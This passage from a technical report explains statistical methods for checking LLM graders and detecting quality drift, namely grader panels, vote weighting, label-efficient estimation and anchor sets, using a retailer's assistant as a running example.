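The panel's ranking of models also matched that of Chatbot Arena's voters more closely than any single member's ranking did. Its gains over the best member were tiny on the question sets, where graders only had to check whether a reply contained a reference answer, but it cost less than a seventh as much as GPT-4 Turbo. Verga and colleagues also found that, on one question set, each model they graded got its most inflated score when it graded itself. Using a panel dilutes this bias.

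These results suggest using a panel when its members are about equally accurate or when nobody knows which is best. If one grader is clearly better, as on SNLI, the others can outvote it when it is right.

A team with labels can also choose graders that make different mistakes. Li and colleagues tried every possible panel of five and of seven from their 32 models. They could always make a panel of the most accurate individual graders more accurate by replacing one or two of them with graders ranked 15th or lower. The gains were only 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points, and are likely to be smaller on new data because the researchers chose and tested the panels on the same items.

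### Weighting the votes

A simple majority counts every grader's vote equally. Kohli tried three alternatives. The first, the Dawid–Skene method from 1979, needs no human labels. It starts with a provisional answer for each item, estimates each grader's error rates from those answers, updates the answers using the new rates and repeats. But if several graders share a mistake, their agreement makes it look correct. The second, accuracy weighting, uses human labels to give more weight to better graders. The third also uses human labels, and gives less weight to graders whose errors overlap.

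| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple majority | 72.0% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Dawid–Skene | 70.7% | 77.6% | 89.5% | 92.7% |
| Accuracy weighting | 72.2% | 77.7% | 88.7% | 92.7% |
| Overlap weighting | 72.4% | 78.4% | 86.2% | 94.1% |

Kohli reports that established methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and the independent prediction, with Dawid–Skene achieving this maximum on AlphaNLI. The figure excludes overlap weighting, which Kohli considered unstable because it closed 20.6% of the gap on RewardBench but made the panel worse on AlphaNLI.

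Kohli goes too far in concluding that no weighting scheme can overcome the shared errors. None of the three methods Kohli tested gave all the weight to the best grader, which would have closed 46% of the gap on SNLI, 33% on AlphaNLI and 41% on RewardBench. Some of that advantage is luck, because Kohli identified the best grader on the same items, but a lead of 6.5 points on 1,000 SNLI items is too large to be mostly luck.

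Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, make the case for modelling the shared errors directly. Their method needs only the graders' scores:

1. It measures how each pair of graders' scores move together after accounting for all the other graders.
2. It separates links between particular graders from hidden factors that affect many graders at once.
3. It treats the strongest hidden factor as the quality of the reply, and the weaker ones as shared biases.
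4. It weights the graders by how strongly their scores follow the quality factor.

On a set of peer reviews, one of the supposed biases had a 0.49 correlation with review length, so the method seems to have found a preference for long texts.

The largest improvement was on the UltraFeedback dataset, where CARE's average error was 26.8% lower than a majority vote's. Simply averaging the graders' scores achieved most of this gain, reducing the error by 19.4%. On yes-or-no and preference questions, one of CARE's two versions was the most accurate method on five of six datasets. But on one of those five, the winning version was right 69.5% of the time and the other 54.3%, below the majority vote's 62.6%. A team without labels could easily choose the wrong version.

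The third step is the main weakness for detecting drift. If most graders believe that shops accept returns for 30 days, that belief could be the strongest factor in their scores for replies about returns, and CARE would treat it as quality. Zhao and colleagues suggest using a small set of human-rated items to identify the quality factor when the assumption may not hold. They tested only small graders, with at most 14 billion parameters, whereas Hossain and colleagues found more shared errors among leading models. Kohli argues that CARE would face the same limit as the other methods but did not test this.

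### Nine votes on one conversation

Panels can also cause false alarms if the team treats every vote as independent. Suppose the retailer's nine graders score 500 conversations a night, and an analyst runs a significance test on all 4,500 votes. If votes on the same conversation have a correlation of 0.391, the standard error of the average is about twice what the test assumes. A nightly test against a fixed baseline at the 5% level would then raise a false alarm about one night in three.

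Hossain and colleagues compared counting votes with counting pairs on samples of 100 pairs of replies, using ten small graders. In 28% of the samples, the difference between the replies was significant when they counted votes but not when they counted pairs. The retailer can avoid the problem by combining the nine votes on each conversation into one score and testing the 500 scores.

### Disagreement and drift

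Disagreement within a panel is a useful guide to which replies people should read. On MNLI, Kohli's panel was right on 63.1% of the items its graders disagreed on and 90.9% of the unanimous ones. A person would therefore find about 37 panel mistakes in 100 split items, compared with about nine in 100 unanimous ones.

Changes in how the graders disagree can also help explain an alarm. If one grader's pass rate falls while the others' stay level, the provider may have changed that grader. But that grader may instead be the only one that catches a new kind of error, in which case outvoting it would hide the decline. To tell which, the team has to read some of the replies that only that grader failed.

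Disagreement among graders needs occasional checking against human labels, because graders can appear more independent while the panel gets worse. In one experiment, Hossain and colleagues changed the reference answers to concentrate errors in a subgroup of graders. The effective number of votes, calculated from the correlation between votes, rose from 3.4 to 6.0 even as the majority's decisions became less reliable.

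Agreement is even weaker evidence that nothing has drifted. Suppose three graders unanimously pass 800 of 1,000 replies each week, and an update makes the assistant quote the wrong return period in 40 of those 800. If each grader independently caught 90% of such errors, all three would miss only one error in 1,000, so unanimous passes would fall by about 40. If all three graders treat the wrong period as correct, the panel will still report 800 unanimous passes, and adding a fourth grader that does the same won't change that.

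## Deciding whether an update is worse with few human labels

If every grader on a panel accepts the wrong return period, the retailer needs people who know the policy to read some of the replies. Their time is expensive, so the retailer needs to learn as much as possible from each label. Several methods do this by combining a few hundred human labels with the grader's cheap verdicts on the remaining replies.

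### Subtracting the grader's average error

Suppose the grader scores 10,000 answers and passes 90% of them. The retailer picks 200 of the 10,000 at random for people to label. People pass 84% of this sample and the grader passed 91% of it, so the grader's pass rate was seven points too high. Subtracting seven points from 90% gives an estimated pass rate of 83% for all 10,000 answers.

Statisticians call this prediction-powered estimation. It works even if the grader consistently misses one kind of failure, because the people who label the sample can see it. But the sample has to be random. If the retailer labels conversations because customers complained about them, it will overestimate the failure rate.

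The precision depends on how often people and the grader disagree. Suppose they disagree on 13% of the sample: the grader passed 20 answers that people failed, and failed six that people passed. The grader's error on an answer is then 1, −1 or 0, with an average of 0.07 and a variance of 0.13 − 0.07² = 0.125. The standard error of the estimate is

√(0.125/200 + 0.90 × 0.10/10,000) = 0.025, or 2.5 percentage points.

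Without the grader, the 200 human labels would give an estimate of 84% with a standard error of √(0.84 × 0.16/200), or 2.6 points. The grader's 10,000 verdicts therefore add as much information as 12 more human labels would. If people and the grader disagreed on 20% of the sample, the corrected estimate would be less precise than one based on the labels alone.

A weighted version fixes this. The same estimate can be written as 84 − (91 − 90) = 83. The sample was one point easier than the full set according to the grader's verdicts, so the correction subtracts that point. When the grader is unreliable, subtracting only part of the point is better. The best fraction is roughly the covariance between human and grader verdicts divided by the variance of the grader's verdicts, or 0.55 here. The estimate becomes 83.5% with a standard error of 2.3 points, which is about as precise as using 245 human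 labels without the grader, instead of 200.

That is still too imprecise for most updates. With 200 labels before and 200 after an update, the retailer has an 80% chance of detecting a fall of about nine points.

### Correcting with known error rates

The other common correction uses two rates: how often the grader passes good answers (*g*) and how often it passes bad ones (*b*). If *q* is the true share of good answers, the grader passes a share *gq* + *b*(1 − *q*). Solving for *q* gives

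*q* = (share passed − *b*) / (*g* − *b*).

This is called the Rogan–Gladen correction. Once a team has measured the two rates, it can correct every later score without new labels, as long as the rates stay the same.

Suppose the retailer's grader passes 95% of good answers and 20% of bad ones. The provider then updates the grader without notice, and it starts passing 50% of bad answers. Over the same period, the assistant gets worse:

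| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| True share of good answers | 80% | 70% |
| Good answers the grader passes | 95% | 95% |
| Bad answers the grader passes | 20% | 50% |
| Score on the dashboard | 80% | 81.5% |
| Corrected with the old rates | 80% | 82% |
| Corrected with the new rates | 80% | 70% |

Correcting with the old rates turns a ten-point decline into an apparent two-point improvement. If the grader had stayed the same, the dashboard score would have fallen to 72.5% and the correction would have given the right answer, 70%.

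The rates can also go out of date when only the assistant changes, as in the earlier example of a blind-spot grader whose miss rate rose from 60% to 73%.

Prediction-powered estimation has the same weakness if the team reuses a sample labeled before the change. The grader's average error was zero then, so the old correction would leave the new score at 81.5%. In a new random sample of 200 answers, people would pass about 140 and the grader about 163, which would show that the grader is now too lenient.

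*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) may contain a real example of a grader that changed. It describes an experiment that used the snapshot `gpt-4o-2024-08-06` as the evaluator and ran eight times in May 2026 and eight times in June. The measured effect averaged 1.18 in May and was exactly zero in all eight June runs. The paper attributes this to a silent model update, but a fault in the experiment's software could also produce exact zeros.

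### Putting bounds on the error rates

A small sample gives poor estimates of the grader's error rates. Of the 200 answers in the first example, people failed only 32, and the grader had passed 20 of those, or 63%. The true rate could plausibly be between 45% and 77%. With the measured rates, the Rogan–Gladen formula estimates a pass rate of 81%, although people passed 84% of the sample. The grader's pass rate was one point lower on the full set than on the sample, and the formula triples that difference.

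*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) limits this instability by keeping each error rate within a range. Its method finds the failure rate and the two error rates that best fit both the human labels and the grader's verdicts. It estimates the ranges from the same human labels, using a 75% interval for each rate. In the example, the grader's pass rate on bad answers would have to lie between about 52% and 71%. The ranges narrow as more labels are added.

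The ranges reduce random error, but if they exclude the true rates, they introduce a bias that collecting more data won't remove. When most answers are good, an error in the assumed pass rate for good answers shifts the estimate more than an equal error in the rate for bad answers. With the earlier grader and 80% good answers, assuming that it passes 96% of good answers instead of 95% lowers the estimate by 1.1 points, while assuming that it passes 21% of bad answers instead of 20% lowers it by 0.3 points.

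A team could also set the ranges from experience, but those can become outdated too. If the retailer had assumed that its grader passes between 15% and 30% of bad answers, it would have concluded from the dashboard score of 81.5% that between 79% and 83% of answers were good, when the true figure was 70%.

On real sets of toxic comments and unsafe replies, Shen and colleagues reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all answers alike. A version that groups answers by the grader's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. Because this error is roughly inversely proportional to the number of labels, these reductions are equivalent to having about 10% and 43% more labels. The reductions were largest when labels were scarce. In the main tests, much larger models graded small, weak ones.

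### Why a weak grader saves at most half the labels

A better formula can't extract much more from a weak grader. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, showed that each human label can do the work of at most

1 / (1 − *r*²)

labels, where *r* is the correlation between human and grader verdicts. In the first example *r*² is 0.19, so a label is worth at most 1.23 labels, even with an unlimited number of grader verdicts. They also proved that, for pass-or-fail verdicts on a random sample, no unbiased method does better than the weighted correction.

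Their main result is that *r*² can't exceed one half if the grader agrees with people no more often than the system is right. In that case, using the grader reduces the number of human labels needed by at most half.

Suppose 84 of 100 answers are good. A grader that passes everything agrees with people 84 times, but its verdicts contain no information. At best, another grader that agrees at most 84 times catches all 16 bad answers but wrongly fails 16 good ones, so only half of the answers it fails are bad. In that case *r*² is 0.40 and a human label is worth 1.7 labels without the grader. As the system improves, this best-case value approaches two.

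The limit applies when grading is about as hard as answering. It matters most for the newest models, because they may be better than any available grader. If a task is much easier to check than to do, the grader may make far fewer mistakes than the system. With a grader that makes half as many mistakes, each human label could be worth up to four labels used without a grader.

A grader that passes this threshold doesn't always greatly reduce the number of human labels needed. The grader in the first example agrees with people 87% of the time, slightly more often than the assistant is right, but it reduces the number of labels by only 18%.

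In experiments on MMLU and on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with expert verdicts, Dorner and colleagues found that a human label combined with a model's grades was worth less than two human labels alone, except when leading models graded the much weaker Llama-2-7B. Using the grader's probabilities instead of its pass-or-fail verdicts helped, but a label was still worth less than two when the system was about as strong as the grader. These models are all old now, but the limit is a mathematical result that doesn't depend on them.

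A weak grader can also get the direction of an update wrong if nobody corrects its scores. Suppose a grader knows the right answer to 80 of 100 yes-or-no questions and marks a system by comparing its answers with the grader's own. The old version of the system answers those 80 and five others correctly, and the new version answers another five correctly. The grader marks these extra correct answers as wrong and the system's incorrect answers as right, so its score falls from 95% to 90% when true accuracy has risen from 85% to 90%.

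### Comparing two versions on the same questions

To judge an update, the retailer can run both versions on the same questions. Each question scores +1 if only the new version is right, −1 if only the old version is right, and 0 otherwise. The average score is the change in accuracy. If the new version alone is right on 90 of 1,000 questions and the old version alone on 40, accuracy has risen by five percentage points.

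When the two versions give the same answer, the question adds 0 to the difference in their accuracy whether that answer is right or wrong, so nobody has to label it. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) builds a method called DISCERN on this fact. Suppose a model sorts customers' messages by topic, and its two versions disagree on 2% of them. The update can't have reduced accuracy by more than two percentage points, so a team that tolerates a five-point fall can approve it without any labels.

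When the disagreement rate is too high for that, DISCERN samples the disagreements for people to label. A grader may help choose which ones, but its verdicts don't enter the estimate, so a bad grader may waste labels but won't make the result wrong. In Balachandran's tests, mostly on simple classifiers, 56% of harmless updates needed no labels. Updates that did need labels took a median of 327, compared with 2,906 when people labelled everything in turn.

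An engineer can safely approve an update because its disagreement rate is low, but not because that type of update seems harmless. Storing the classifiers' weights less precisely left accuracy almost unchanged, but another compression method, which might also seem harmless, lowered it by a median of 14 points.

The guarantee covers classification and similar tasks, but not open-ended text that needs a grader. Two versions of the retailer's assistant will word almost every reply differently, so exact agreement would rarely remove the need for a human label.

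### Better, worse or unchanged

*Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) presents a method called SOLD that also uses the grader's predictions in the estimate. The user chooses a tolerance, such as five points, and SOLD classifies the change in the system's performance as an improvement larger than the tolerance, a decline larger than the tolerance, or a change within it. The third verdict is useful because a test that finds no significant decline may have had too little data to detect one.

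SOLD starts with a fixed pool of questions and both versions' answers. For each question, the grader gives the probabilities that only the new version is right, that only the old one is right, and that both are right or both are wrong. People then label one question at a time, and SOLD stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

SOLD measures the evidence with four e-processes, betting games used for continuous monitoring. Each game bets on a different claim about the change: that it is above +5 points, below −5, below +5 or above −5. SOLD accepts a claim when the money in its game has grown 40-fold, and declares the update unchanged when it has accepted both of the last two claims. The threshold is twice the usual 20 because, whatever the true change, accepting either of two claims could cause a wrong decision. The total risk of a wrong decision is then at most 5%, whenever labelling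 stops.

### Why the confident cases need labels

The SOLD paper found that Neyman allocation, the standard rule for choosing which questions to label, can be a very poor choice for a test that stops early. The rule chooses each question with a probability proportional to the standard deviation of the grader's prediction, so it favours the questions on which the grader is least certain. For a fixed number of labels, this minimises the variance of the estimate if the grader's probabilities are correct.

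Each label produces its own estimate of the change:

average prediction + (label − prediction) / *r*,

where *r* is how often the rule picks that question compared with purely random sampling. Dividing by *r* gives more weight to questions that the rule rarely picks, so that the estimate remains unbiased.

Suppose the grader predicts an average improvement of nine points, or 0.09. On one question, it gives a 99% probability that only the new version is right and splits the remaining 1% evenly between the other outcomes, so its prediction is 0.985. If people find that only the old version is right, the label is −1, which is 1.985 below the prediction. The estimate from this label is about −1.9 with *r* = 1 and about −19.8 with *r* = 0.1.

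The player must set each bet before seeing the question and keep it small enough that no possible label can make the player's money negative. In this example, the largest safe bet is about 0.5 at *r* = 1 and about 0.05 at *r* = 0.1. Even if the grader is right about this question and the true improvement is nine points, showing that the improvement exceeds five points takes at least about 1,800 draws on average with the smaller bet, while the larger bet might need only 180.

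Neyman allocation would choose this question about a sixth as often as one on which the grader gives each version a 40% chance of being the only correct one. As the grader becomes more confident, the rule picks questions like the first even less often, and the bets have to shrink further.

SOLD therefore sets a minimum sampling rate for each question, in proportion to how far the label could fall below the prediction. It samples a question more often than this minimum if another label there would make the money grow faster. It recalculates the rates as labels arrive and mixes in some random sampling, in case the grader is confident but wrong.

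### How many labels the design saves

Zhou and colleagues compared SOLD with six alternatives in simulations and on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. The simulations used pools of 3,000 questions, a tolerance of five points and graders that were between 84.1% and 99.9% accurate. These are the average numbers of labels as multiples of SOLD's:

| How the method chooses questions | Simulations | MMLU-Pro |
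|---|---|---|
| SOLD | 1 | 1 |
| At random, with the grader's predictions in the estimate | 1.16 | 1.36 |
| By a rule for tests of fixed size | 1.35 | 3.14 |
| Half Neyman allocation, half at random | 1.64 | 1.82 |
| At random, without the grader | 2.45 | 5.41 |
| Only disagreements, as in DISCERN | 2.88 | 6.65 |
| Neyman allocation | 6.49 | 9.47 |

Most of SOLD's advantage over unaided random sampling comes from including the grader's predictions in the estimate. Choosing the questions well reduces the number of labels needed by a further 14% or so in the simulations and 26% on MMLU-Pro. With the least accurate grader in the simulations, random sampling needed only 4% more labels than SOLD, so a team with a mediocre grader loses little by using random sampling.

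The MMLU-Pro savings are much larger than one half because the grader, Claude Opus 5.5, was far better than the models it graded, such as Llama-2 and Mistral-7B. When only one version was correct, the grader chose it at least 97.5% of the time. A retailer whose assistant is as capable as its grader should expect a much smaller saving.

The number of labels also depends on how often the two versions give the same answer. SOLD needed between 23 and 159 labels when they agreed on 85% of the simulated questions, and between 128 and 1,535 when every answer differed, as free-text answers usually do. The 1,535 was for an improvement of seven points with the least accurate grader, and a 99.9% accurate grader still required 518. For the same improvement, Neyman allocation needed 1,426 labels with a 93.3% accurate grader and 2,743 with the 99.9% accurate one.

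One test used real free-text answers to almost 5,000 trivia questions. Human annotators had already marked the answers from five systems, ranging from an early retrieval system to GPT-4 and Bing Chat. SOLD needed the fewest labels in 12 of 16 comparisons. But when an improvement exceeded the tolerance by only 0.8 to 2.4 points, SOLD still needed about half as many labels as it would have taken to label every question on which the answers differed.

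No method made a wrong decision in the 28,800 runs on real questions. In simulations with deliberately distorted graders, 11 of 384,000 runs ended in a wrong decision. Bad predictions mainly increased the number of labels needed. When the grader was severely overconfident, SOLD needed almost twice as many labels without the option that adjusts the grader's probabilities to the labels collected so far as it did with it.

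SOLD's guarantee also holds if the grader changes, because the method only requires predictions to be fixed before each draw. The retailer can store the grader's predictions for the whole pool at the start and use them to finish the comparison, even if the provider changes the grader the next day.

The retailer also has to store the old assistant's answers, since the provider may withdraw the old version. For a conversation with several turns, the retailer can compare the two versions' next replies to the same stored history. Comparing later replies is harder, because a real customer might have responded differently to each version.

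The 5% risk applies to each decision separately, so it builds up over repeated updates, as it does with nightly tests. Balachandran divides a single 5% risk among all future updates, giving each a smaller share than the one before. Later comparisons therefore need somewhat more labels, but the number grows slowly.

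## Using fixed human-labelled items to tell whether the system or the grader changed

Fresh human labels can correct a grader's verdicts, but the retailer would need new ones every time the grader might have changed. The retailer can check for a change with less labelling by keeping some old replies with their human labels and having the current grader score those replies again. Researchers call a fixed set of items with unchanging human labels an anchor set.

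Exam boards check human markers in the same way. In NAEP, the US school assessment, current scorers rescore some answers from an earlier year so that the new scores can be compared with the old ones. *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) points out that the same problem arises when a company revises an automated scoring engine.

Li's *Who Drifted* uses this idea to monitor language-model graders continuously with an alarm. A second alarm monitors the live scores, and a rule uses both alarms to classify the result as no change, a change in the system, or a change in the grader.

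### What can move an anchor score

An anchor's result depends on the old reply, its human label and the current grader, and only the grader can change. If an update makes the retailer's assistant quote the wrong return period, its new replies get worse, but the anchor replies stay the same. So if the anchors' average score moves by more than chance explains, the grader must have changed. The grader here includes its scoring prompt and settings as well as its model, so adding a new refund policy to the prompt could move the anchor scores.

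The earlier "x" test can show that the model behind the grader has changed, but not whether the change affects the grader's scores. Regrading the anchors checks the scores directly.

Li puts all scores and labels on a scale from 0 to 1 and calculates a gap for each re-scored anchor:

gap = (grader's score − human label + 1) / 2.

A gap of 0.5 means the grader and people agree, and a gap above 0.5 means the grader was more generous than people were. If the grader gave a reply 3 out of 4 and people gave it 2, the scores are 0.75 and 0.5, and the gap is 0.625. The baseline is the average gap over the whole anchor set when monitoring begins.

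The human labels cancel out when you compare the average gap between grader and labels at two different times. Suppose the average label on the anchors is 0.60, and the grader's average score falls from 0.70 to 0.62. The gap shrinks from 0.10 to 0.02, a change of 0.08. The change would still be 0.08 if the average label were 0.30. The retailer could therefore detect a change in its grader by rescoring unlabelled replies and comparing the results with their old scores. The labels help it decide how to respond. In this example, the new grader is closer to people on average, so the retailer may want to keep it and set a new baseline.

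The choice of anchors can make scorers seem to have changed when they haven't. In an example from Donoghue and Sgammato, scorers give a 1 or a 2 equally often, whatever mark an answer had before. If the team re-scores 50 answers previously marked 1 and 50 previously marked 2, the average stays at 1.5. If 90 of the 100 answers had a 2, the average falls from 1.9 to 1.5, and the scorers seem to have become stricter. If 80 of the 100 had a 1, it rises from 1.2 to 1.5, and they seem to have become more lenient.

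The retailer would have this problem if it chose only replies that its grader had passed. Some of those passes would be due to chance, so an unchanged grader would fail a few of the replies the second time. To avoid this, the retailer can choose the anchors, score them again and use only the new scores as the baseline.

The same version of a grader can score the same items differently between runs. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* tested this by having graders score the same items twice. The rank correlation between the two runs was between 0.68 and 0.82 for most graders, but only 0.34 for a Mistral model. Li's experiments leave out this noise because Li stored one score per reply for each version of the grader and reused it. In live use, averaging several runs would give a more reliable baseline.

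### Two alarms and a waiting window

In Li's design, a cheap grader, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scores every live item, and a stronger one, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scores a random 30%. Prediction-powered estimates combine the two sets of scores. After every fifth live item, the strong grader also re-scores one randomly chosen anchor (a fixed human-labelled item).

The system alarm uses a separate betting game for each quality (such as helpfulness) in each topic, so five qualities and six topics make 30 games. Each game consists of bets that the average score has fallen more than 0.05 below its healthy level. The alarm goes off when the money in any game has grown 300-fold, which keeps the chance of ever raising a false system alarm to at most 10%.

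The grader alarm plays the same kind of game with the anchor gaps. For each quality, one game bets that the grader has become stricter and another that it has become more lenient. In the first, each anchor multiplies the money by

1 + bet × (baseline gap − new gap).

Tracking five qualities takes ten games. This alarm goes off when the total in any one game has grown 100-fold, which again limits the risk of a false alarm to 10%.

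The verdict depends on which alarms go off and when:

- **None:** neither alarm goes off.
- **Grader:** the grader alarm goes off alone, before the system alarm, or within a set number of items after it.
- **System:** the system alarm goes off, and the grader alarm does not follow within that number of items.

Li calls this number of items the guard window. The rule waits because a stricter grader also lowers the live scores and can set off the system alarm by itself. A worse assistant can set off the grader alarm only by coincidence. When only the system changes, the chance of a "grader" verdict is therefore at most 10%, however long the window. In Li's tests, this wrong verdict occurred in 2 of 60 runs on each of two datasets.

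### The race between the alarms

When the grader becomes stricter, both alarms start moving towards their thresholds. The verdict is wrong if the system alarm reaches its threshold before the other alarm does, and the gap is longer than the waiting window.

Li tested this on HelpSteer2, a set of chatbot replies with human ratings, and on TL;DR, a set of summaries of Reddit posts. Li used 1,498 items from each. Each simulated stream had 1,200 of these items, with a change after the first 300, and each condition had 60 streams. In the first test, the grader change was artificial: Li lowered the strong grader's scores by 0.25 and added some noise. In half of the 120 runs on each dataset the system got worse at the same time, and Li counts "grader" as the correct verdict for those too. These results are for a window of 50 items:

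| Anchor set | Wrong "system" verdicts, HelpSteer2 | Wrong "system" verdicts, TL;DR | Median delay of the grader alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 anchors, one re-scored every 5 items | 0 of 120 | 6 of 120 | 120 and 140 items |
| 50 anchors, one re-scored every 20 items | 98 of 120 | 112 of 120 | 420 and 440 items |

The smaller set seems to have failed more because of its slower schedule than its size. On HelpSteer2, the alarm's delay was 120 items with one anchor every five items, and 420 items with one every 20. Those delays amount to 24 and 21 anchor scores, so the alarm needed about the same amount of evidence both times. A retailer with only 50 labelled replies could therefore re-score them more often, although so few might not include the kind of reply that the grader now scores differently.

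Improving the system monitor can make the verdicts worse. In tests with a real grader change on HelpSteer2, the share of runs with a wrong "system" verdict rose from 3% to 33% when Li replaced a weak system monitor with one that samples 30% of items. The better monitor reacted faster to the changed grader's scores, and the anchor checks were too slow to detect the grader change first. A team that uses more strong grading on live traffic therefore also has to re-score its anchors more often.

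### Two real changes of grader

Li also tried two real changes to the grader. The first replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash. Flash is a smaller model from a different line, so this was a bigger switch than a routine update, though Li calls it a silent version bump. Even so, scores changed only slightly, with most averages rising by 0.02 to 0.07. For the second change, Li kept the same model but gave it a stricter prompt, with instructions to reserve the top mark for flawless work and to choose the lower mark when torn between two. This lowered four of the five HelpSteer2 averages by 0.04 to 0.15 and all four TL;DR averages by 0.10 to 0.23.

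These are the results when only the grader changed, with 200 anchors and one re-scored every five items. The window for the stricter prompt is 300 items:

| Change | Dataset | Correct "grader" verdicts | Median delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | HelpSteer2 | 60 of 60 | 498 items |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | TL;DR | 50 of 60 | 555 items |
| Stricter prompt | HelpSteer2 | 57 of 60 | 370 items |
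| Stricter prompt | TL;DR | 60 of 60 | 205 items |

With 50 anchors and one re-scored every 20 items, the grader alarm detected the switch to Flash in only 7% of runs on each dataset. The faster schedule needed about 100 anchor scores to detect the switch, but this slower one produced only 45 between the switch and the end of the stream. It might have detected the switch on a longer stream.

As Li acknowledges, the switch to Flash doesn't test the race, because the system alarm responds only to falling scores and Flash mostly raised them. A more lenient grader is dangerous because it can hide a real decline.

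The stricter prompt does test the race. Counting the runs in which the system also got worse, a window of 50 items gave 29 wrong "system" verdicts out of 120 on HelpSteer2, a window of 150 gave 18, and a window of 300 gave 10. On TL;DR, where the prompt lowered scores more and the grader alarm was faster, the numbers were five, one and zero. (Li's abstract gives the last result as 240 correct verdicts out of 240, but the table behind it has only 120 runs.)

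A window of 300 conversations covers about 14 hours of the retailer's traffic and adds only 60 anchor scores. That is a long time to wait if the assistant is giving customers the wrong return period. The retailer could instead have the grader re-score all 200 anchors as soon as the system alarm goes off, which would cost 31 cents at Li's prices.

Li didn't test this, but a study of essay grading suggests it would work. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 2,377 school essays and compared older and newer versions of some of the models. Re-scoring 20 essays was enough to detect four of five version changes at least 86% of the time. Detecting the smallest change took about 100 essays.

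Sunkavalli compares each essay's new score with its old one. Li compares each anchor's gap with the average gap for the whole set, so a reply on which the grader was always unusually generous adds noise. Storing each anchor's old score would remove much of that noise at no extra cost.

### What the monitoring costs

Li reports a cost of about 0.64 times that of having the strong grader score every item. A call to the cheap grader costs an eighth as much as a call to the strong one, so using it to score every item contributes 0.125. Having the strong grader score a 30% sample adds 0.30, and the anchors add 0.20. With the 300-item window, which produced the best verdicts, the cost on HelpSteer2 was between 0.68 and 0.71.

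Li's design would save the retailer very little. At Li's assumed price of $0.00156 for a strong call that reads about 600 tokens, strong grading of all 500 conversations would cost 78 cents a day, and the design would save 28 cents of that. Real customer conversations are longer and cost more to grade, but a missed decline could easily cost the retailer far more than the difference. In Li's tests on one mild decline, strong grading of every item missed it 2% of the time and took a median of 327 items to detect it, while the 30% sample missed it 28% of the time and took about 585. For a company with a million conversations a day, the design would save about $560 a day, which makes the choice harder.

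A cheaper version of the design, which costs 0.21, starts with almost no strong grading and adds more as evidence of a decline builds up. However, it missed the same decline in 95% of runs.

### Comparing alarms on the same anchor scores

Li also ran two older kinds of alarm on the same anchor scores. One was the rolling test mentioned earlier, a z-test at the 5% level that compares recent gaps with the baseline after every new anchor score. The other was the Page–Hinkley test, a relative of CUSUM, with a threshold set on 60 other unchanged streams. Each cell gives the result for HelpSteer2 and then for TL;DR:

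| Method | False alarms on unchanged streams | Found the switch to Flash | Found the stricter prompt | Found the artificial change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling z-test | 75%, 67% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% | 73%, 83% |
| Page–Hinkley | 8%, 3% | 8%, 40% | 65%, 100% | 100%, 100% |
| Betting | 3%, 3% | 97%, 83% | 97%, 100% | 97%, 100% |

The z-test's detection rates are the same for every change because it went off in every run. In 16 of 60 HelpSteer2 runs and 10 of 60 TL;DR runs, it did so before anything had changed, and the table counts those as failures. It was faster than the betting method, with a median delay of 130 items instead of 498 for the switch to Flash on HelpSteer2. But an alarm that goes off on most unchanged streams tells the on-call team almost nothing. (The betting method's 97% on HelpSteer2 probably has the same explanation, with two of 60 alarms coming too early.)

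The z-test is a weak baseline because it makes no allowance for repeated testing. Li calls it the industry default but cites no evidence of how many companies use it. Page–Hinkley is a fairer comparison, and the betting method was much better than Page–Hinkley at finding the subtle switch to Flash and usually faster. Li did not include ADWIN, which did well in Farran's tests, so it's unclear whether betting is the best choice for anchor scores.

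### Declines confined to one topic

Li's system alarm worked less well than the grader alarm. When only the system got worse, the verdict on HelpSteer2 was "system" in 41 of 60 runs, "none" in 17 and "grader" in two. On TL;DR it was "system" in 56 of 60.

The HelpSteer2 decline affected only the helpfulness of replies on creative topics. This was the mild decline that Li's pooled monitor never detected. If six topics get equal traffic, a fall in one of them moves the overall average by a sixth as much. The alarm allows a fall of 0.05, so the score in that topic would have to drop by more than 0.30 before the pooled average broke the limit. These are the shares of runs in which a pooled monitor and a topic-by-topic monitor found the decline:

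| Decline | Share of items the strong grader scored | Pooled | By topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 10% | 0% | 2% |
| Mild | 20% | 0% | 50% |
| Mild | 30% | 0% | 72% |
| Severe | 20% | 32% | 88% |
| Severe | 30% | 42% | 95% |

Splitting by topic helps, but it needs enough strong grades in each topic. With a 10% sample, the topic-by-topic monitor was almost as bad as the pooled one.

Li simulated these declines by filling the affected topic with replies that the strong grader had scored low and the cheap one high. Only 21 replies met the criteria for the mild decline and one met those for the severe decline, so Li repeated them many times in the streams. A real update would produce more varied bad replies, and the cheap grader would probably catch some of them.

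Detection also depends on which topic and quality the decline affects. When Li tested declines in 28 combinations of topic and quality in HelpSteer2, the system alarm found at most a quarter of them in 14 combinations, including every one that involved maths, complexity or verbosity, compared with 68% for creative helpfulness. Li attributes the low rates to a cheap grader that is uninformative on those items and to a shortage of suitable bad replies.

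Topic-by-topic monitoring also depends on choosing the right topics. *Detecting Interpretable Subgroup Drifts* (2024) describes software that searches the training data for combinations of attributes, then tests each resulting group separately against a reference period. For the retailer, this might produce a group such as "kettles bought as gifts", which people would be unlikely to include in a list of topics.

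More groups make each one harder to monitor. With ten times as many games, Li's alarm would need the money to grow 3,000-fold instead of 300-fold, which takes about 40% longer at the same rate of growth. Each group would also have fewer conversations. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* recommends asking experts in the field how large a group and how large a decline are worth detecting. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) suggests a test that can detect a local decline without a list of groups, even when overall performance is stable. The paper leaves open how to identify the group responsible.

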